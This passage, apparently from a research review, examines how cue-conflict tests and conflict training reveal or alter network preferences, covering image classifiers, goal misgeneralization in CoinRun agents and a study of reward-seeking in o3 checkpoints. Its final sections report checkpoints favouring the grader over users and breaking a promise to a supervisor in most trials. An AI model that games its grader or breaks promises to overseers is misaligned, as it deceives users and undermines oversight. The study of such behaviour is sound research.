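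This real-world evidence supports the same conclusion as the original conflict test, but it is limited. The sample is small, both networks are long out of date, and most of the figurines stood against plain backgrounds, without the surroundings that help networks recognise objects. Photographs of glass animals are also rare, and the networks may have seen few or none in training, so these pictures may lie outside the training distribution even though they are natural.

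Computer graphics offer a compromise between natural and edited images. In *3DB* (2021), researchers put seven animal skins on eight three-dimensional models of objects and rendered them in near-photographic quality from many angles. They tested a ResNet-18 on objects it had recognised with their normal surfaces. The new skins reduced its accuracy by 90% to 95%, and its answers usually matched the skin better than the object. The texture stayed on the object and followed its curves, so the preference for texture cannot be due to style transfer or to texture in the background. But the combinations of object and skin are still unfamiliar.

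Larger natural collections exist for a different pair of cues, an animal and its background. CounterAnimals divides real photographs of animals into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, and networks do worse on the second group. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that, for the models it examines, reliance on the background cannot account for the whole gap. If so, the size of the gap does not show how much those models rely on the background.

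Photographs of animals in unusual places may also differ in other ways, such as the animal's pose, its distance from the camera or the light. An experimenter who edits an image can hold these factors constant, but one who collects photographs has to match them across photographs or measure the differences and correct for them. The same would apply to photographs of hairless cats and glass elephants.

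## What happens when conflicts are introduced by training

Putting some conflict inputs in the training data makes them familiar, so the network's answers to them are no longer extrapolation. But any label for a blue triangle rewards one of the cues, so this training produces a different network from the one whose preference was in question. The remedy of Hase and colleagues would have the same problem here.

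### A few conflicts in the two-weight network

The two-weight network shows how severe this cost can be. Suppose that a share p of its training inputs are conflicts, half of them (1, −1) and half (−1, 1), and that the target is still x1. The average squared error is now

(1 − p)·(w1 + w2 − 1)² + p·(w1 − w2 − 1)²

The tied inputs affect only the sum of the weights, and the conflict inputs affect only the difference. Both squared errors are zero only when the weights are (1, 0), so gradient descent with a small enough step size reaches those weights from any starting point, however small p is. Networks A, B and C, which had different preferences after training on tied cues, all learn to follow cue 1 and ignore cue 2.

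They may take a long time to get there. Each step multiplies the sum's distance from 1 by 1 − 4η(1 − p) and the difference's distance from 1 by 1 − 4ηp, where η is the step size and p is the fraction of inputs that are conflicts. With η = 0.05 and p = 0.01, network C fits the tied inputs almost perfectly after 30 steps, but its output on (1, −1) has moved only from −0.8 to −0.70, so it still follows cue 2. It switches to cue 1 after about 294 steps. The original preference therefore survives only if training stops early enough.

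A researcher could also count the steps needed to reverse the preference. A stronger preference takes longer to reverse, and a network that started with an output of −3 on the conflict input would need about 693 steps. Alternatively, the researcher could train two copies of the network, one with conflicts that reward cue 1 and one with conflicts that reward cue 2. After 30 steps their outputs are −0.70 and −0.81. Averaging them cancels the opposing effects of training and gives −0.75, which is the original preference shrunk by 6%.

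Both methods work here because the network learns equally fast from either kind of conflict. A deep network may learn one cue much more easily than the other. The number of conflicts it needs would then depend on how easily it learns the rewarded cue and how strongly it relied on the other one.

### How many conflicting images it takes

*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) varied the share of conflicts in training images of handwritten digits. Each image had six independently adjustable properties: position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture. A network learned to name one of these properties. In one version of the training data, a second property was always tied to the first. In other versions, the two disagreed in 5%, 10% or 20% of the images. The test images showed the combinations that were missing or rare in training.

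When the task was to name the shape and hue was tied to it, ResNet-18 got none of the conflict images right, but it got 98% right when 5% of the training images were conflicts. The table gives the network's accuracy on conflict images for each property, averaged over the five properties that could be tied to it. Guessing would score 33%. In the last column, the second property was unrelated to the answer, so that column gives the network's accuracy without a competing cue.

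| Property to name | No conflicts in training | 5% | 10% | 20% | Second property unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Hue** | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Lightness** | 57 | 93 | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| **Size** | 33 | 93 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| **Shape** | 41 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| **Texture** | 2 | 39 | 47 | 54 | 62 |

Adding conflicts to training is an impressive remedy for unwanted preferences, but it fails to measure the original preference for most of these properties. Networks trained on tied cues nearly always followed position and often ignored shape, but with 5% conflicts the two properties score 100% and 99%. Texture is the exception, since it lost most heavily at first and also needed the most conflicts. Part of the difficulty, even so, is that the network named texture correctly only 62% of the time when nothing competed with it.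 A share well below 5% might have preserved more of the original differences, but the experiment has no condition between 0% and 5%.

The share of conflict images needed in training also depends on how much of the network can change. Eulig and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, froze its convolutional layers and trained only a new final layer. Its accuracy on shape rose from 33% without conflicts to 51% with 5% and 67% with 20%. When a ResNet-50 was trained from scratch, its accuracy on shape rose from 42% without conflicts to 99% with 5%.

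Conflicts involving some classes also taught the networks little about the others. In one version, two shapes appeared equally often in two colours, while a third shape always had its own colour. The networks could have learned from the first two shapes that colour was a poor guide, but when the third shape appeared in an unfamiliar colour, ResNet-18 was on average only 2 points more accurate than when all three shapes had been tied to colours in training. A network can thus follow shape for some classes and colour for another, so it doesn't always rely on a single cue.

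For photographs, 5% may be far too few. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a faint texture over small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object. The object always determined the label, and the team varied how often the texture matched that label. The table shows how often networks gave the texture's class when texture and object disagreed. The middle column gives results for training only a simple classifier on top of a frozen image representation, such as the output of an existing network, and the last column gives results for training the whole network.

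| Training images in conflict | Texture chosen, frozen representation (%) | Texture chosen, whole network trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 86 | 100 |
| **25%** | 29 | 75 |
| **50%** | 18 | 56 |
| **75%** | 10 | 29 |
| **90% (texture unrelated to label)** | 5 | 7 |

Even when texture was wrong in a quarter of the training images, the networks trained from scratch classified three-quarters of the conflict images by texture. With texture unrelated to the label, they named the object in only 31% of conflict images, compared with 57% for the classifiers on frozen representations. In a related experiment on digits, Park and colleagues found that conflicts in training helped most when a simple classifier could easily identify the digit's shape from the frozen representation. This fits the results on both datasets. Fewer conflicts are needed when the rewarded cue is easier to learn, so the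 share needed to change a network's behaviour does not measure its original preference alone.

The same study includes a suppression test, in which the team removed the texture from the images. Tied classifiers, which were trained without any conflicts, identified the object in 11% of conflict images, barely above the 10% chance rate, but in 36% without the texture. They had learned something about the objects that the conflict test did not reveal, much as network C made some use of cue 1 while following cue 2.

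Preferences that training creates this way can disappear quickly. The networks that had chosen texture 7% of the time chose it 83% of the time after one more pass through training data in which texture was again highly predictive. After 48 passes, they always chose it. A conflict test on a network trained in several stages may therefore mostly reflect the last stage.

### When conflicts in training do not decide the answer

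Conflicts in training are more useful as evidence when the network prefers the cue that is wrong more often in those conflicts. In one experiment in *What shapes feature representations?*, the input was a string of 32 bits. Half the bits carried an easy cue, which a single layer could extract, and the other half carried a harder one, which required combining bits. The harder cue matched the label in 90% of examples, and the researchers varied the easy cue's match rate from 50% to 100%. When the easy cue matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the harder one.

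If the two cues made their errors independently, they disagreed in 26% of the training examples, and the harder cue was right in 69% of those. So the network had seen conflict inputs during training, and their labels favoured the harder cue overall, yet it preferred the easier one. Extrapolation cannot explain this preference. In later work on predictivity and availability, Hermann and colleagues found the same preference with cues that differed in scale.

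These experiments support the defenders of conflict tests on an important point. They show that the bias towards easily learned cues seen when cues are tied also operates on inputs inside the training distribution, so it is not just a quirk of how networks respond to unfamiliar inputs. But they don't show how much a particular network trained on tied cues used each cue, because training on imperfect cues produces a different network.

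Labelling half of the conflicts according to each cue, to avoid favouring either, pulls the difference between the weights in the two-weight network towards zero. The original preference keeps its sign for a while but shrinks, and with enough training there is none left to measure.

### The moved coin

Training agents on conflicts raises the same problems, and also the question of whether the agent had a goal at all. In the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, the agent generally ran past the coin once the coin was no longer at the end of the level. An agent that ignores coins still picks up many by accident, because they often lie in its path, so the team calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that calculation predicted, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

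*CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, reports figures for a similar comparison. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a simple program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%. The agent could have gained the extra 3.63 percentage points by avoiding monsters and lava better, without being attracted to the coin. Without the simple program as a baseline, the agent would seem to have learned the intended goal because it reached the coin in most levels.

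Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the tendency to run past the coin, and higher percentages reduced it further. At 2%, a small loss of reward was apparently enough to change what the agent learned. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in about 55% of the randomized levels, it fails in only 0.9% of all levels (45% of 2%).

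Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why no fixed percentage can be enough in general. They call a level distinguishing if an agent could do as well as possible by a substitute goal, such as reaching the end, and still fall well short on the true one. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the rewards so that the most an agent can lose in any level is 1. An agent that perfectly pursues the substitute goal then loses at most

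α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α

on average. Training never reaches the best possible result exactly. If it stops anywhere within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal can pass. The share needed therefore depends on how thoroughly the training method removes small losses. The theorem shows only that such an agent can exist. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out inductive bias, which affects whether training will actually produce one.

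Their remedy is to have an adversary choose the training levels. It looks for levels with high regret, meaning the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets:

regret = best possible reward in the level − agent's reward in the level

An agent that ignores the coin has high regret on levels where the coin is out of its way, so the adversary selects more of those levels. An agent that comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret provably also comes within ε of the best reward on any mix of the available levels. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes failed to find such an agent.

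This method does more to correct an agent's goal than to reveal it. The adversary's first choices act as a conflict test, because they locate levels where the agent's behaviour departs from the intended goal. Training on those levels then removes that behaviour. The method also needs levels that distinguish the two goals and a reliable reward in those levels, so it can't help when the goals agree in every level that anyone can build.

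The size of the conflicts matters too. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. Fairly small conflicts in training were enough to determine how these agents handled large ones. Langosco and colleagues found less transfer in a maze game, where the agent had to find cheese that was originally always in the top right corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

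### Did the agent have a goal?

Langosco and colleagues infer goals from behaviour by Bayes' rule. To compare two candidate goals, a researcher asks how likely the observed behaviour would be under each:

P(end | behaviour) / P(coin | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | end) / P(behaviour | coin)] × [P(end) / P(coin)]

In the training levels, both goals predict the same path, so the bracketed likelihood ratio is 1 and the conclusion depends entirely on how plausible each goal seemed beforehand. If the coin is moved and the agent runs past it, the ratio becomes large, because an agent pursuing the coin would rarely do that.

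This is good evidence that the coin's position had little effect on the agent's path in the test levels, but weaker evidence that the agent had been pursuing the end of the level. An agent could have learned to keep moving right and jump over obstacles without representing any destination, and the results of the follow-up experiments fit "move right" better than "go to the wall". The paper's definition is meant to separate goals from habits by whether the behaviour is more likely for an agent that pursues some reward than for a policy with no goal. But the answer depends on which simple policies the researcher compares, and "always move right" is a very simple one.

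There is also evidence that the agent had no single goal. Langosco and colleagues found that its actor, which chose the moves, had learned to go in a particular direction, while its critic, which estimated future reward, had learned to associate reward with a particular location. Playing well in training therefore does not imply that the whole agent was pursuing the same goal.

The most defensible description is that the agent had learned to move right, and that nothing in training required it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Adding levels with moved coins teaches it that distinction, so its success afterwards cannot show that the coin, or anything else, was its goal before.

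### Teaching a language model about a conflict

Both remedies discussed so far reward one side of the conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing what a model believes. It tests whether a language model aims to satisfy its users and developers or its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training.

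The team could have stated a conflict in the prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. Instead, they trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

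gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

If the model tends to use comprehensions regardless of what either party prefers, both rates are high and the difference between them is small. A positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show a model acting on those preferences, so this training does not reward following either one. It creates the conflict, and the model's existing tendencies determine how it responds.

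Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow over the run. The clearest example was a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a coding task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leadership that wanted honesty, and 24% of the time when the two preferences were swapped. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% and 9% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

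Comparing checkpoints controls for several problems that affect any single measurement. For example, the documents about graders may be more convincing than those about users, but both checkpoints trained on the same documents, so a fixed difference of this kind cannot explain the growth. Later checkpoints also did not simply become more responsive to any authority they read about. When the team set users against company leadership, or either of these against a fictional European law, the gap changed comparatively little over the run.

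Later checkpoints might also be better at applying what they learn from documents, which is harder to rule out. All four checkpoints could recall the taught preferences when asked directly, but the later ones mentioned them more often while writing code, and usually more accurately. The effect still grew when the researchers kept only answers in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly, but this left few cases. On the ten tasks added to the original four, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers remained. The effect also varied by task. It was strong on short Python problems and the promise task, but mixed on two of the other original tasks.

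The researchers also tested the method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please company leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other tasks, its results suggested that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which other checks had also indicated, and point out that the model's gaps did shift towards the user. This supports trusting changes in the gap more than its absolute value.

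### Motives before the lesson

The researchers acknowledge the main difficulty in applying these results to the original checkpoints, which is that training on the documents produces a new model, while the conclusions concern the old one. The conclusions hold only if the training changed the intended beliefs and nothing else that affects the gap. The researchers did not broadly compare the original and retrained models on unrelated tasks.

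In the promise test, the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents than before. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. The rates of 40% and 24% are therefore poor estimates of how the checkpoint behaved before this training. The difference between them is more trustworthy, provided that the side effect was about equal in both copies.

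There is evidence that the model paid attention to graders before this training. On tests designed to elicit such behaviour, two checkpoints from the run reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30% to 32% of cases and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so the documents did not create the tendency. But the rates barely differ between the checkpoints, so they don't independently confirm that it grew.

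Whether the gap describes a motive depends on what "motive" means. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, within a given range of tasks. This is counterfactual reliance on a belief instead of a visual cue, and the experiment measures it fairly directly. The experiment does not show what produced the model's good behaviour when the grader and user agreed. A model that aimed to help users in ordinary cases, and deferred to the grader only after detecting a disagreement, could get the same score as a model that had always aimed only to satisfy the grader.

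Real training runs may also contain unplanned conflicts. For example, a grader may accept a solution that only passes the tests when the user would have wanted a working program. Reinforcement learning then rewards what the grader accepts. In the digit and coin experiments, conflicts in a few percent of cases were enough to change which cue a network followed. The late o3 checkpoint may have learned to favor the grader from conflicts like these. If so, its responses reflect what training rewarded and are not just extrapolation from cases without conflict. How far this explains the result depends on how often such conflicts occurred during the run.
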